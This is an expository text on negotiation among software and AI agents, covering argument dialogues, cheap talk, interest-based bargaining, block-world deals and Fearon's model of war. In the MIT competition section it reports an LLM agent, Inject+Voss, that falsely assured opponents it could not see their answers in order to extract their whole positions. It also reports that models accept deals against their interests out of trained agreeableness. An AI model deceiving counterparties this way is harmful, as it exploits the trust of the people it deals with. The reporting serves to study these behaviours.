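| Retract | Takes back a proposal or claim | Inform, propose, leave |
| Accept | Agrees to the deal on the table | None, since the talks end with a deal |
| Leave | Gives up | None, since the talks end without a deal |

Suppose A and B have agreed to run their jobs one after the other tonight, but both want to go first. Going first is worth 10 to each. Going second is worth 6 to A and 7 to B.

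B proposes to go first, and A challenges the proposal. B justifies it by saying its results are due at eight in the morning and its run takes six hours. A informs B that A's job will be off the cluster by one, so B could start then and finish at seven. B therefore retracts its claim that it has to go first. It still wants to go first, because an early finish would leave time to repeat the run if something went wrong.

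A then mentions that half of the cluster's machines are out of service until one o'clock. A's job fits on the other half, but B's needs every machine. B challenges the claim about the outage, A points to a notice from the administrators, and B looks it up. Going first is now worth only 4 to B, while going second is still worth 7. B proposes that A go first, and A accepts.

With offers alone, A could have paid B to wait. Going first is worth 4 more to A, and B thought it would lose 3 by waiting, so a payment of 3.5 would have suited both. But A would have been paying B to give up a preference based on a mistake. If A had let B go first instead, A would have got 6 and B 4, when they could have had 10 and 7.

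### Choosing what to say when beliefs conflict

A happened to mention the one fact that mattered to B. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Jennifer Chu-Carroll and Sandra Carberry worked out how a program could find such a fact deliberately. They studied dialogues in which two agents planning together discover that they believe different things, and modelled these dialogues as a cycle of proposing, evaluating and modifying.

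An agent proposes an action or a belief for the shared plan, often with supporting beliefs. The other agent evaluates the proposal from the bottom up, checking whether it accepts each piece of evidence and whether that evidence supports the conclusion. If it can't decide, it asks for more information before going on. If it disagrees, it proposes a modification and gives reasons. The first agent then evaluates the modification as a new proposal, so one cycle can start inside another.

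They applied this to advising university students about courses. Suppose a student says that Dr Smith won't teach logic next term because Smith will be on sabbatical. The adviser knows that Smith has postponed the sabbatical and will teach the course. She could correct the belief about the sabbatical, the belief about the course, or both. If the sabbatical is the student's only reason, correcting that belief should be enough, because he will then drop the belief about the course. But if he has also seen another lecturer's name on the timetable, he will still believe that Smith isn't teaching, and the adviser has to address that belief directly.

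The program makes this choice by predicting what the student will believe after hearing each possible correction. Chu-Carroll and Carberry based the prediction on Galliers's method for revising beliefs according to the strength of the evidence. The program then picks the smallest amount of evidence that it expects will convince the student. This keeps the conversation short and avoids arguing over a mistake that doesn't affect the plan.

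The method assumes that both agents want the plan to be based on true beliefs. A seller who profits from a buyer's mistake could use the same predictions to decide what not to tell the buyer.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Two agents can agree on every fact and still rank the options differently if one cares most about cost and the other about distance. Black and Atkinson's *Agreeing what to do* describes a system in which such agents can settle on an action without agreeing on their values or even fully revealing them.

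In this system, an argument has four parts: an action, the goal it would achieve, a value, and a sign showing whether the action promotes or demotes the value. In "Go to the Italian restaurant, because it is cheap", the action is going to the restaurant, the goal is dinner, and the value promoted is low cost. Arguments for different actions attack each other. So do arguments for the same action that appeal to different values, since the agents may disagree about why to do it. An argument against an action attacks every argument for it.

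Each agent ranks the values by importance and uses its own ranking to decide which attacks succeed. An objection to an action defeats an argument for that action if the agent ranks the objection's value at least as high as the argument's. When two arguments support different actions, one defeats the other only if its value ranks strictly higher. An action is agreeable to an agent if at least one argument for it is undefeated, counting both the agent's own arguments and those it has heard.

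Agents can open a dialogue about a goal, assert an argument, agree to an action, or close the dialogue. On each turn, an agent agrees to a proposed action that it finds agreeable. If there is none, it argues for an action that it does find agreeable, and if it can't do that, it argues against a proposal it dislikes. It closes when it has nothing left to say. The dialogue succeeds if both agents agree to the same action in consecutive moves, and fails if both close.

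In Black and Atkinson's example, two agents have to choose between an Italian and a Chinese restaurant. Agent 1 cares most about distance, then its own enjoyment, then cost. Agent 2 cares most about cost, then its own enjoyment, and ranks distance last. Agent 2 proposes the Chinese restaurant because it is cheap. Agent 1 prefers the Italian restaurant, which is close by, and replies that the Italian one is cheap too. Agent 2's objection is that it would enjoy the Italian food less, but it ranks cost above enjoyment, so it agrees. Agent 1 also agrees, because the Italian restaurant is close, a reason it never gave to Agent 2.

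Black and Atkinson prove that every dialogue of this kind ends, because the agents have a finite number of arguments and can't repeat them. They also prove that any action the agents settle on is agreeable to both, and that if some action is agreeable to both when the dialogue ends, the agents will have settled on one.

The guarantee covers only what each agent has heard. Under these rules, an agent that likes a proposal has no reason to mention its drawbacks. Agent 2 could therefore accept a restaurant that it would have rejected if agent 1 had shared every objection it knew.

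The agents can also miss an action that both would accept if they pooled their arguments. Black and Atkinson show this with letters for the values, but a concrete example is easier to follow. Suppose two agents are deciding whether to go to a Thai restaurant. Agent 1 ranks a short walk first, then low prices, then quiet, then good food. Agent 2 ranks good food first, then low prices, then quiet, then a short walk. Agent 1 knows that the food is good and the prices are high. Agent 2 knows that the restaurant is quiet and close by.

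Agent 2 argues for the restaurant because it is quiet. Agent 1 ranks cost above quiet, so it objects that the restaurant is expensive. Agent 2 also ranks cost above both of the advantages it knows of, so it gives up on the restaurant. Neither has anything more to say, and they close the dialogue. If agent 2 had mentioned the short walk instead, agent 1 would have accepted. The good food would have persuaded agent 2, but agent 1 never mentioned it because agent 1 wasn't in favour of going.

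Black and Atkinson suggest that each agent should build a model of what the other values and choose its arguments accordingly. If hearing that a place is quiet doesn't persuade someone, they probably don't value quiet highly, and the next argument should appeal to something else.

Two agents who want to agree will still always reach an impasse, whatever arguments they choose, if each knows of only one action, the two actions serve different values, and each agent ranks the value served by its own action higher. Black and Atkinson propose a further dialogue about the values themselves. If one agent ranks cost, food, distance and the other ranks distance, food, cost, both might move food to the top to reach an agreement. Some disagreements about values would remain. They had not yet built this part, and the whole system relies on agents not misleading each other or disputing the facts.

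### Arguments in a society of agents

Karunatillake and colleagues complain that research on argument-based negotiation mostly starts with two agents and extrapolates to many, and that it has produced more proofs than experiments. To see what arguing does for a whole society, they simulated agents that had to allocate tasks. The agents' roles give them obligations to each other, such as Andy's obligation to write a thesis for his supervisor. An agent may want to spend its time on something else, have two obligations that clash, or be unaware of an obligation because it doesn't know everyone's role.

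When an agent fails to meet an obligation, the other agent can claim compensation or ask why it failed. Agents can also negotiate about the obligations themselves and trade them.

When agents had imperfect knowledge of their society, those that argued did better than those that didn't, even when much of the information was missing. Letting agents trade obligations helped further, because they could transfer a claim on another agent's help to one that had more use for it.

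The benefit of arguing shrank as the number of obligations in the society grew. An obligation gives one agent a claim on another's help, and an agent with many such claims can let one go without a dispute. Similarly, in Karunatillake and Jennings's simulation of agents buying services, arguing helped most when a buyer knew few sellers. The two results agree, which is encouraging, although overlapping teams designed both studies.

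The setup of the 2009 simulations favours argument because whether Cindy is Andy's project manager has a definite answer, so the agents can settle who owes what by exchanging information. The results are weaker evidence about conflicts in which everyone already knows the facts but wants different things.

### Bargaining, arguing and cheap talk

Some philosophers think exchanging reasons differs in kind from exchanging offers. Jürgen Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which speakers try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to influence others for their own ends. Someone who argues in earnest claims to be saying something true, to be acting rightly and to mean what they say, and the hearer can challenge any of these claims. In Habermas's ideal discussion, participants accept a claim only because the better argument supports it.

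Jon Elster applied the contrast between bargaining and arguing to the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789. Delegates who bargain make threats and promises, which work if the others believe the speaker can and will carry them out. Delegates who argue make claims that the others judge as valid or not, so in principle a delegate with no power can win. In Philadelphia, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that the small states might find a foreign ally if the large states had their way. When others objected, he turned the threat into a warning, which has the form of an argument, by explaining that he had only meant to predict what would happen.

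Elster points out that self-interested people often have good reason to argue, because an appeal to fairness moves an audience more easily than a plain demand. But a speaker who has appealed to a principle can't easily drop it later when it no longer suits them. And if the principle fits the speaker's interest too perfectly, listeners become suspicious, so the speaker may have to choose one that serves that interest less well.

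Consistency matters in the cluster example too. Suppose A argues on Monday that the shorter job should go first. If A has the longer job on Tuesday, B can quote that argument from the record. A then has to let B's job go first or publicly retract the principle, whether or not A believed it on Monday.

Factual claims are more of a problem. A gained 4 by going first, so it had a reason to tell B that half the machines were down whether or not they were. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that the hearer can't verify. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such messages can still convey information between self-interested agents, and worked out how much.

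Suppose A knows how many hours its job needs, but B knows only that the number is between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. A sends B a message, and B then decides how long to let A use the cluster. B wants to give A exactly the time the job needs, while A wants one extra hour as a safety margin. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between the time B gives A and the time that agent wants A to have.

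A can't credibly state exactly how many hours it needs. If B believed the figure, A would add an hour, and if B expected that and subtracted an hour, A would add two. But A can credibly say whether it needs under or over three hours. B responds with the average of the range A names, which is 1.5 or 6.5 hours. If A needs exactly three hours, it would like four, which is midway between those two responses, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. If A needs less than three hours, it prefers 1.5, and if it needs more, it prefers 6.5, so it has no reason to lie.

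In this example, A can choose among *N* informative messages as long as 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, where *b* is the extra time A wants as a fraction of the whole range. Here *b* is 0.1, so A can use at most two messages, because two give 0.4 and three give 1.2. If A wanted only a quarter of an hour extra, it could use up to four. If it wanted two and a half hours extra or more, none of its messages could tell B anything useful. A's messages can therefore be more precise when the agents' interests are closer. Even then, communication may fail, because if B ignores every message, A may as well send nonsense, and then B is right to ignore it.

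When the agents only need to coordinate, cheap talk can work very well. If A announces that it will take the cluster and B believes it, B yields, and A then has every reason to take the cluster.

About the broken machines, by contrast, A wanted B to believe the same thing whether or not it was true, so B was right to ignore A's word and look up the notice. B didn't need to trust A about finishing at seven either, since it could add six hours to one o'clock. An argument that the hearer can check works just as well when the speaker is insincere. Self-interested agents can therefore get much of what Habermas hoped for from argument without having the attitude he called for, as long as they ask for the evidence.

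### What worked in a large competition

The chair negotiations come from a competition led by MIT researchers, who wanted to know how far advice that works for human negotiators carries over to AI agents. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the paper's publication in PNAS in June 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues invited people from around the world to write instructions for a negotiating agent, and 278 took part. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Each agent received the same opening instructions, which were to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow the participant's advice.

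In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated over a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract, and each met every other agent in both roles. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations. Each contract covered several issues, so agents could create value by conceding on issues that mattered less to them in exchange for gains on those that mattered more. An agent that failed to agree on a contract got 500 points out of a possible 3,500.

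Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions separately for warmth and dominance, from 0 to 100. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own needs. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the instructions, and those ratings agreed well with the model's. An agent could score high on both scales. For example, Therapist 2.0, which sold the chair for $126, got 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance.

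The table shows how often the agents reached a deal and what differences were associated with an extra 50 points of warmth, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Exercise | Deals reached | Change in own result, all negotiations | Change in own result, deals only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 |
| Used chair | 68% | +$3 | −$1 (no clear effect) |
| Employment contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points |
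| Rental contract | 63% | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents reached more deals in all four exercises. They tended to get slightly worse terms in those deals, but they still did better on average because agents scored so much lower without a deal. On the employment contract, two agents that agreed shared about 4,300 points, compared with 1,000 for two that failed. The total hardly varied from one deal to another, and warmth made no clear difference to it, so warm agents created more value almost entirely by failing less often.

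Roughly three in ten negotiations ended in an impasse. In the chair negotiations, every impasse was a mistake, because a price between $40 and $120 would always have left both agents better off. One seller, named The Art of the Deal, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its buyer said the shop charged $120, and the seller said the shop would pay it $40, so each knew the other's alternative. The buyer offered as much as $125, then went back to $120, and left when the seller insisted on $140. The seller, which had told the buyer not to waste its time with low offers, turned down $85 more than the shop would have paid.

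Dominance had no clear effect on how often agents reached a deal. When they did reach one, a 50-point increase in dominance was associated with about $4 more for the chair and 28 more points on the employment contract, but no clear difference for the table or the rental contract. The same increase was also associated with about two more messages per conversation.

Warm agents asked more questions and expressed more thanks, which may be part of why they reached deals, though the researchers did not vary these habits separately. People chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explain about 1 per cent or less of the variation in what agents earned across negotiations.

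Many of the reasons the agents gave each other had little effect. A very warm seller called Mr. Nice Guy asked $100 for the chair. The buyer replied that the shop had a similar one for $120 and asked for a price closer to that, which would have meant paying more. The seller missed this opportunity, offered $90 and eventually accepted $80. A stronger model would be less likely to make this mistake, so the exact figures may not hold for 2026 models.

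Another agent, Inject+Voss, asked its opponents to write down their next two offers and their final one, and assured them that it would not be able to see the answer. Opponents who believed this revealed their whole position, and the agent came second in value claimed. The assurance was cheap talk, since the agent gained by giving it whether or not it was true, and a careful opponent would have ignored it. Opponents' ratings of the negotiation put Inject+Voss in the bottom 12 per cent of agents. These ratings lowered its overall ranking, but it could not lose future business because the agents had no memory of earlier meetings.

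NegoMate, the agent that earned the most points on the contracts, prepared in private before it spoke. It ranked its objectives, set a walk-away point, considered what the other side might want and planned its concessions. It came second in opponents' ratings and third in value created, so its good results did not come at its opponents' expense.

After the preliminary round, participants saw how their agents had done and could rewrite them. The 157 who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average. In the preliminary round, warmer agents had earned more and dominance had made no clear difference.

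## Changing the circumstances so that the conflict disappears

If every arrangement under discussion leaves at least one agent worse off than no deal, better arguments or a warmer tone can't produce a deal, and the agents have to find a new arrangement. They can look for another way to reach one agent's goal or change the terms, for example by dividing the resource, taking turns, trading concessions on different issues, having one agent pay another, or drawing lots.

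### Asking what a demand is for

Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010), in *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation*, give the example of a customer who wants to rent a car for four days. The customer will pay at most $250 and the seller won't go below $300, so they can't agree on a price for the car. The seller asks what the car is for, learns that the customer has to get to a conference in Sydney, and points out that flying would be cheaper. They agree on a plane ticket for $250. If the seller earns $100 on the ticket, as much as it would from renting out the car for $400, it loses nothing by giving up the rental.

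This is interest-based negotiation, a form of argument-based negotiation in which agents tell each other the goals behind their demands. Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced it for human negotiators in their book *Getting to Yes*. Iyad Rahwan, one of Pasquier's co-authors, adapted it for software agents in his 2004 doctoral thesis.

Agents who explain their goals can also discover that those goals never conflicted. Zlotkin and Rosenschein mention a husband who wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and a wife who wants to drive the car to a baseball game. Her taking the car clears the garage for him, but they would seem to be in conflict if each asked only for the car keys.

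Agents can find substitutes even by asking very simple questions. Hussain and Toni's *Bilateral Agent Negotiation With Information-Seeking* describes programs that swap resources after asking each other whether they have or want a particular item. Each program starts with a list of items, any one of which would meet its goal.

Suppose agent X has an apple and wants a pear. Agent Z has a pear and is shopping for someone whose cake needs either a banana or an apple. Z asks X for a banana, but X doesn't have one. If the conversation ended there, neither agent would get what it wants. But X asks whether Z has a pear and whether Z wants an apple. Z says yes to both, so X offers the apple for the pear, and Z accepts.

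X had to ask about apples by name, and Z could agree only because apples were already on its list. If Z had said that it needed fruit for a cake, X could have suggested the apple at once, even if the baker had never thought of using apples. Hussain and Toni's agents can't do this because their lists never change.

Asking about goals doesn't help if neither agent has anything that would serve the other's goals. In one of Hussain and Toni's cases, an agent has two items and needs only one, but it won't give up the spare because the other agent has nothing it wants. It would lose nothing by giving up the spare, so even a small payment could be enough to persuade it. In another case, three agents each have an item that one of the others wants, but no two of them can make a direct swap. One would have to accept an item it can't use and trade it to the third agent, which makes sense only if it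 knows what the third agent wants.

### How much asking helped in a simulation

Pasquier and colleagues compared agents that could only bargain to agents that could also ask about goals. Each agent had four possible plans for reaching its goal. Each plan used up resources, some of which belonged to the other agent. The agents knew every plan for every goal, but they didn't know which goal the other was pursuing, and they misjudged the value of resources they didn't own.

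An agent that only bargained picked its cheapest plan and asked another agent for the resources it lacked. The two agents then exchanged offers about the payment, each moving halfway towards the other's last offer, until one accepted or both reached their limits. If they failed to agree, they dropped their plans and tried the next cheapest ones.

The other agents bargained in the same way, but after a failure they asked each other what the resources were for. The agent asked would give its immediate goal, such as getting to Sydney. If the asker knew of plans for that goal that it believed were cheaper, it suggested the one that would earn it the most. If it knew of none, it could ask what the goal itself was for. An agent that received a suggestion trusted it and adjusted its estimates until the suggested plan looked slightly cheaper than its own. Then they bargained again.

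Pasquier and colleagues varied the agents' estimates of each other's resources from 70 per cent too low to 70 per cent too high and ran 168,200 negotiations for each of three scenarios. When both agents had goals and both could ask, they reached 8.1 more goals per 100 negotiations, or about four more each. When both succeeded, the combined cost of their plans was also about 68 lower; a single resource was worth between 50 and 500. Asking made no difference when both agents overestimated each other's resources, because their first offers were so generous that they agreed at once.

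These gains are modest, perhaps partly because of the simulation's design. Every agent knew every plan from the start, so a suggestion could only correct a wrong estimate of a plan's cost, as when the customer learned how cheap flights were. The simulation didn't measure what an agent gains by hearing of a possibility it hadn't thought of, which could well be worth more. But the agents always believed each other's suggestions, which probably made asking look safer than it is.

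### Dividing, taking turns, trading and paying

Agents can sometimes keep their goals and change only how they share a resource. To divide it, they have to tell each other how much they need, and each may have a reason to exaggerate, as A had when it wanted a safety margin on the cluster. If both pad their requests, the total can exceed the supply, and a division that would have suited both appears impossible. Some goods also lose most of their value when divided.

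Agents that take turns, as those on the cluster did, also have to say how much they mind waiting. Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider three agents sharing a communication line that only two can use at once. Two of the agents need it for two units of time each, and the third needs it for three. One agent therefore has to wait two units before it can start. Everyone is finished after four units if that agent has a short job, and after five if it has the long one.

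The agents care only about their own waiting, so the faster schedule is no more attractive to the one that has to wait. If each compares a schedule with having the line to itself, one of them will always refuse, and nothing will get done. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore judge a deal by taking what the agent's goal is worth to it, meaning the most it would be willing to do to reach the goal, and subtracting what it has to do under the deal. An agent can then accept a wait that it would rather have avoided.

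The agents in the MIT competition could trade concessions on the issues already in their contracts. Agents can also bring in new issues to trade, which negotiation researchers call issue linkage. Suppose a software supplier has agreed to deliver in March and provide one year of support. The supplier wants to deliver in May instead, but the customer refuses because the supplier would gain 6 and the customer would lose 4. The customer wants a second year of support, but the supplier refuses because the customer would gain 7 and the supplier would lose 3. If they make both changes together, each gains 3.

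To find this trade, they need to tell each other which change matters more to them, though not exactly how much. Either side can bluff. If the customer pretends that it needs delivery in March when it could easily wait until May, it can demand something from the supplier in return for waiting, even though waiting does it no harm.

If there is no second issue, the supplier can make a side payment. Paying the customer 5 to accept delivery in May leaves both better off by 1. But they now have to discuss amounts, which gives the customer a reason to say that the delay costs it more than 4 and the supplier a reason to say that it saves less than 6. If both exaggerate too much, they will conclude that no payment could satisfy them both. An agent may also have no money, or no authority to spend it.

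An agent without money can promise a favour instead. Zlotkin and Rosenschein leave such favours out of their model. They note that an agent that could owe unlimited favours could keep settling old promises by making new ones.

### Agents that want different final states

A schedule can't resolve a conflict between two agents that want the same object to end up in different places, because the object can end up in only one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein study such cases in a toy world where blocks stand in numbered slots on a table. Picking up a block takes one unit of work, and so does putting it down. An agent's goal is the set of final arrangements that would satisfy it, and it gets no credit for coming close.

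They sort encounters by how the agents would feel about being alone in the world:

- In a cooperative situation, the agents can reach both goals in a way that leaves each better off than it would be alone.
- In a compromise situation, some deal that reaches both goals is worth accepting, but each agent would rather have been alone.
- In a conflict situation, no deal that reaches both goals is worth accepting to both agents.

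An encounter can also be cooperative for one agent and a compromise for the other. In each of these examples, the white block starts in slot 1 and the black block in slot 2:

| Situation | Agent 1 wants | Agent 2 wants | Cost of one goal, alone | Cost of both goals, together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | White alone in slot 2 | Black alone in slot 1 | 4 | 4 in total, 2 for each agent |
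| Compromise | White in slot 2, on top of some other block | Black in slot 1, on top of some other block | 2 | 8 in total, 2 for one agent and 6 for the other |
| Conflict | White on top of black in slot 2 | Black on top of white in slot 1 | 2 | Impossible |

In the cooperative example, an agent working alone has to move the other block out of the way first. When the agents work together, each lifts one block and the blocks swap places. In the compromise example, each agent alone would put its block on top of the other's. To satisfy both, they have to fetch two grey blocks from slot 3 as bases, which is much more work.

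Suppose the goals in the compromise example are worth 3 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2. The goals are worth 9 in total and the work takes 8, which leaves 1 to share. The agents can share it equally by drawing lots for the two roles, with agent 1 getting the light role seven times out of eight. Agent 1 then does 2.5 units of work on average and agent 2 does 5.5, so each gains 0.5. If the goals had been worth only 3 and 4, the encounter would have been a conflict, even though an arrangement exists that satisfies both agents.

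The agent that values its goal more does more of the work, so each agent has a reason to understate its goal's value. If agent 2 claims that its goal is worth only 5, its expected work falls to 5. Its real gain doubles to 1, and agent 1 gains nothing. Agent 1 can do the same by claiming 2 instead of 3. If both do it, the claimed values add up to only 7, and they reject a deal that would have benefited both.

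Zlotkin and Rosenschein looked for rules that would discourage this. They consider encounters like two agents approaching a narrow bridge from opposite ends, where each can see that the other wants to cross but not how long it would wait. Under both sets of rules they tested, the agents declare at the same time what their goals are worth to them. The strict rules end the talks if both declare less than the effort their goals would take alone. This discourages low claims, but it also rules out deals between agents whose goals are worth the effort only if they work together. The tolerant rules allow these deals, but then each agent can gain by understating what its goal is worth. Honesty is not the best strategy under either set of rules.

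### Tossing a coin, and when to toss it

In a conflict, the agents can toss a coin and let the winner carry out its goal alone, but they must first agree on the odds. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use Nash's rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two agents' gains. If agent 1 wins with probability *p*, its expected gain is *p* times its gain from winning, and agent 2's is (1 − *p*) times its own gain from winning. The product is therefore *p*(1 − *p*) times a fixed number, so it is largest when *p* is one half, however much each agent would gain from winning.

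A lottery like this requires hardly any disclosure, and an agent can't improve its odds by exaggerating, but the result can be wasteful. If winning is worth 8 to one agent and 2 to the other, a fair coin toss gives them a combined 5 on average, while letting the first agent win would give them 8. With a side payment of 4, each would get 4. A lottery also fails if one agent already has what it wants, because that agent has no reason to agree to the toss.

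Agents can often do better by working together before they toss the coin, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a semi-cooperative deal. In one example, agent 1 wants to move a block from slot 2 to slot 3, and agent 2 wants to move the same block to slot 1. Both also want to reverse the order of two blocks stacked in slot 4. Each agent's whole goal is worth 12 to it. Achieving that goal alone would cost an agent 10, with 8 for reversing the stack and 2 for moving the disputed block.

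The deal works as follows:

1. The agents agree on an intermediate state, a joint plan for reaching it, and the odds of the coin. Here, the intermediate state has the stack reversed and the disputed block still in slot 2.
2. They carry out the plan together. Each agent lifts one of the stacked blocks and puts it back in the new order, at a cost of 2.
3. They toss the coin.
4. The winner moves the disputed block where it wants it, which costs another 2. The loser leaves the block there.

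The winner gains 12 − 2 − 2 = 8, and the loser is down by the 2 it spent on the stack. With a fair coin, each can expect a gain of 3. If they had tossed at the start, the winner would have had to do everything alone for a gain of 2, and each could have expected only 1. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein print a gain of 4 for the semi-cooperative deal, but that calculation leaves out what the loser has spent. Their general formula gives 3.)

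An agent's expected gain is *q*(*w* − *c*) − *j*, where *q* is its chance of winning, *w* is the worth of its goal, *c* is the work needed to finish alone from the intermediate state, and *j* is its share of the joint work. If each goal were worth only 8, neither agent would gain by pursuing its goal alone, but the deal would still give each an expected gain of ½(8 − 2) − 2 = 1.

The coin may need to be weighted when the agents value their goals differently. Suppose agent 1's goal is worth 12 but agent 2's is worth only 7. With a fair coin, agent 2 could expect to gain only 0.5, because it would barely recover the work it put in. Nash's rule gives agent 2 a 60 per cent chance of winning, so agent 1 can expect to gain 2 and agent 2 can expect to gain 1. An agent can therefore gain again by understating its goal's worth, which it couldn't with the simple coin toss.

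Two agents may prefer a semi-cooperative deal even when they could reach both goals. In another example, both agents want to reverse the same two stacks, and each also wants to place five blocks in ways that get in the other's way. Each agent's goal is worth 26, and achieving both goals costs each agent 24 on average, for a gain of 2. If they instead reverse the stacks together and toss a coin to decide who places their five blocks, the winner gains 12 and the loser loses 4, so each gains 4 on average.

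This happens because the goals are barely worth their cost. If each were worth more than 30, the agents would do better to achieve both. The result also assumes that the agents care only about their average gain. A principal who can't risk losing might reasonably tell their agent to take the certain 2.

### Promising to help after losing

The loser of a semi-cooperative deal has nothing left to do except stay out of the way. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's most general type of agreement, the multi-plan deal, the agents toss a coin to choose whose goal to pursue, and then both work toward it.

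In their example, agent 1 wants to reverse the stack in slot 3 and leave the one in slot 2 alone. Agent 2 wants the opposite. Each goal is worth 10 and would cost an agent 8 to achieve alone. The agents can't do anything useful together before the toss, since work on either stack would go against one agent's wishes. If the winner of the toss works alone, each agent can expect a gain of 1. If the loser helps, the job costs each of them only 2, so the winner gains 8 and the loser loses 2, for an average of 3.

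Each agent gains more than the 2 it would have gained alone in the world, because the two promised to help each other even though their goals contradict each other.

But once the coin has landed, the loser would save 2 by walking away. The winner would then do all the work and gain 2 instead of 8. If both agents expect this, the deal is worth no more than an ordinary coin toss. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents keep their public commitments and that someone can monitor and enforce them. The agents therefore have to disclose enough about their work for others to check it. Otherwise, a loser might handle its blocks very slowly and claim to be helping.

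### When more options make things worse

Zlotkin and Rosenschein argue that letting agents consider semi-cooperative deals will sometimes lead to a better agreement and never to a worse one. This is true for the two agents jointly if they know all their options and lose nothing by considering more, since they can always go back to the old deal, but one of them can still end up worse off. Suppose the best deal so far gives two agents 5 each, and someone thinks of one that gives the first agent 4 and the second 8. The product of their gains rises from 25 to 32, so under Nash's rule they switch to the new deal, and the first agent loses 1. The first agent therefore has a reason to keep such ideas to itself unless the second can compensate it.

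Talking about goals also gives agents opportunities to lie. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, agent 1 wants the black block in slot 2 on top of a grey block, and agent 2 wants the white block in slot 1 on top of another grey block. Each agent would need 8 units of work to reach its goal alone, and neither will do more than that. Together, they can reach both goals with 8 units in total, with one agent doing 2 and the other 6. They draw lots for the roles, so each does 4 units on average and gains 4.

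Now suppose agent 1 falsely says that any block will do as a base. It could achieve that goal alone with only 2 units of work, so it appears to have no reason to do more. Agent 2 takes the heavy role and gains 2. The only arrangement that satisfies both agent 2's real goal and agent 1's false one is the one agent 1 actually wanted. Agent 1 gains 6 instead of 4.

This lie would be hard to spot because agent 1 seems to be making things easier by asking for less. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not find rules that make honesty the best policy when agents' goals are private. Pasquier and colleagues could not show that honesty was best for their agents either, though they found no clear case in which an agent could work out a profitable lie from what it knew.

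Answering honestly can also hurt an agent. If the seller in the car example earned more from flights than from cars, and knew about the conference from the start, it could pretend to have no cars left or raise their price. Pasquier and colleagues therefore had their agents ask about goals only after bargaining had failed. This gives the customer a chance to get a car before revealing its goal, but the two go through a failed round of bargaining whenever they can't agree on a car.

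Advice can disrupt a search that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose two agents each have three plans, and only their third choices are compatible. If they only bargain, they try their first choices, then their second, then their third, and reach a deal. But suppose that after the first failure, agent 2 tells agent 1 that agent 1's third plan is actually its best. Agent 1 tries it immediately, while agent 2 is still on its second plan. By the time agent 2 reaches its third plan, agent 1 has moved on, so they never try the compatible pair.

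Pasquier and colleagues say that such cases are rare, but they appear in one set of results. In that scenario, only agent 2 could ask about goals and give advice, and its advice was honest. Agent 1, which disclosed its goal, reached an average of 4.2 more goals per 100 negotiations, while agent 2 reached only 0.2 more. When agent 1 had underestimated agent 2's resources and agent 2 had overestimated agent 1's, agent 2 reached 1.8 fewer goals than it would have by only bargaining. Agent 1 went back to its whole list of plans whenever it received useful advice, but agent 2 crossed off a plan after each failure and ran out first.

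Searching for alternatives also takes time. If a goal has three parts and there are two ways to do each, an agent has 8 plans to compare. With four ways to do each, it has 64. Pasquier and colleagues found that the number of plans was a bigger obstacle than the extra messages. Their agents could also get stuck switching between plans when each suggestion made a different one look cheapest, so the researchers programmed them to detect this and return to plain bargaining.

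Adding an issue can start a new dispute. Suppose the supplier and the customer are discussing a second year of support when they discover that each believes it owns the code. Neither will sign anything until they settle this, so each loses the 3 it would have gained from trading the delay for the support. They could have protected themselves by agreeing beforehand to sign that trade whatever else came up. But if they were going to argue about the code eventually, it may be better to find out before the customer has built its business on it.

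## Conflicts too deep for agreement

Sometimes agents explain what they want and why, go through every schedule, trade and payment they can think of, and still have no deal. There may be no deal worth making. Or a good deal may exist, but the agents can't reach it because they have reason to hide what they know or can't trust each other to keep their word. In other conflicts, one side refuses to trade something it values for anything else, or the two sides disagree about what counts as a reason. These causes need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

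### When no deal is worth making

A buyer who can get a similar bicycle from a shop for $60 won't pay more than that for a used one. If a neighbour has offered the owner $75, no price suits both. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, call this a case with no gains from trade, in which the rational outcome is no deal. They report that in such cases leading language models systematically accept deals that leave them worse off than no deal. They blame this on training that rewards fluency and agreeableness.

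The two need a different outside option or a different deal. Better arguments about the price won't help, because the owner is right about the neighbour's offer. If the neighbour drops out and the owner's next best offer is $50, the two can agree on any price between $50 and $60. If new brakes cost the owner $3 and make the bicycle worth $20 more to the buyer, any price between $78 and $80 works for both.

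The alternatives here came from a shop and a neighbour, so they could add up to more than the buyer and the owner could get from each other. That total is limited when the alternative is a fight over the thing in dispute. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two sides that can split $100 or fight for it. Each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each side $20. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

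Suppose A and B could fight over a prize. A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would use up resources worth *a* to A and *b* to B, measured as fractions of the prize. If neither side minds risk, both prefer a peaceful split whenever A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Such a split always exists because fighting uses up value and creates none.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this. The two sides recognise that there is one true probability that A would win, even if they estimate it differently. They don't prefer risk, so half of the prize for certain is at least as good to them as an even chance of all or nothing. And they can divide the prize. He concludes that scholars of war were wrong to assume that rational states often face a deadlock in which no deal would suit both. If rational states fight, something must be stopping them from finding the deal or keeping it.

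### When agents have reason to hide what they know

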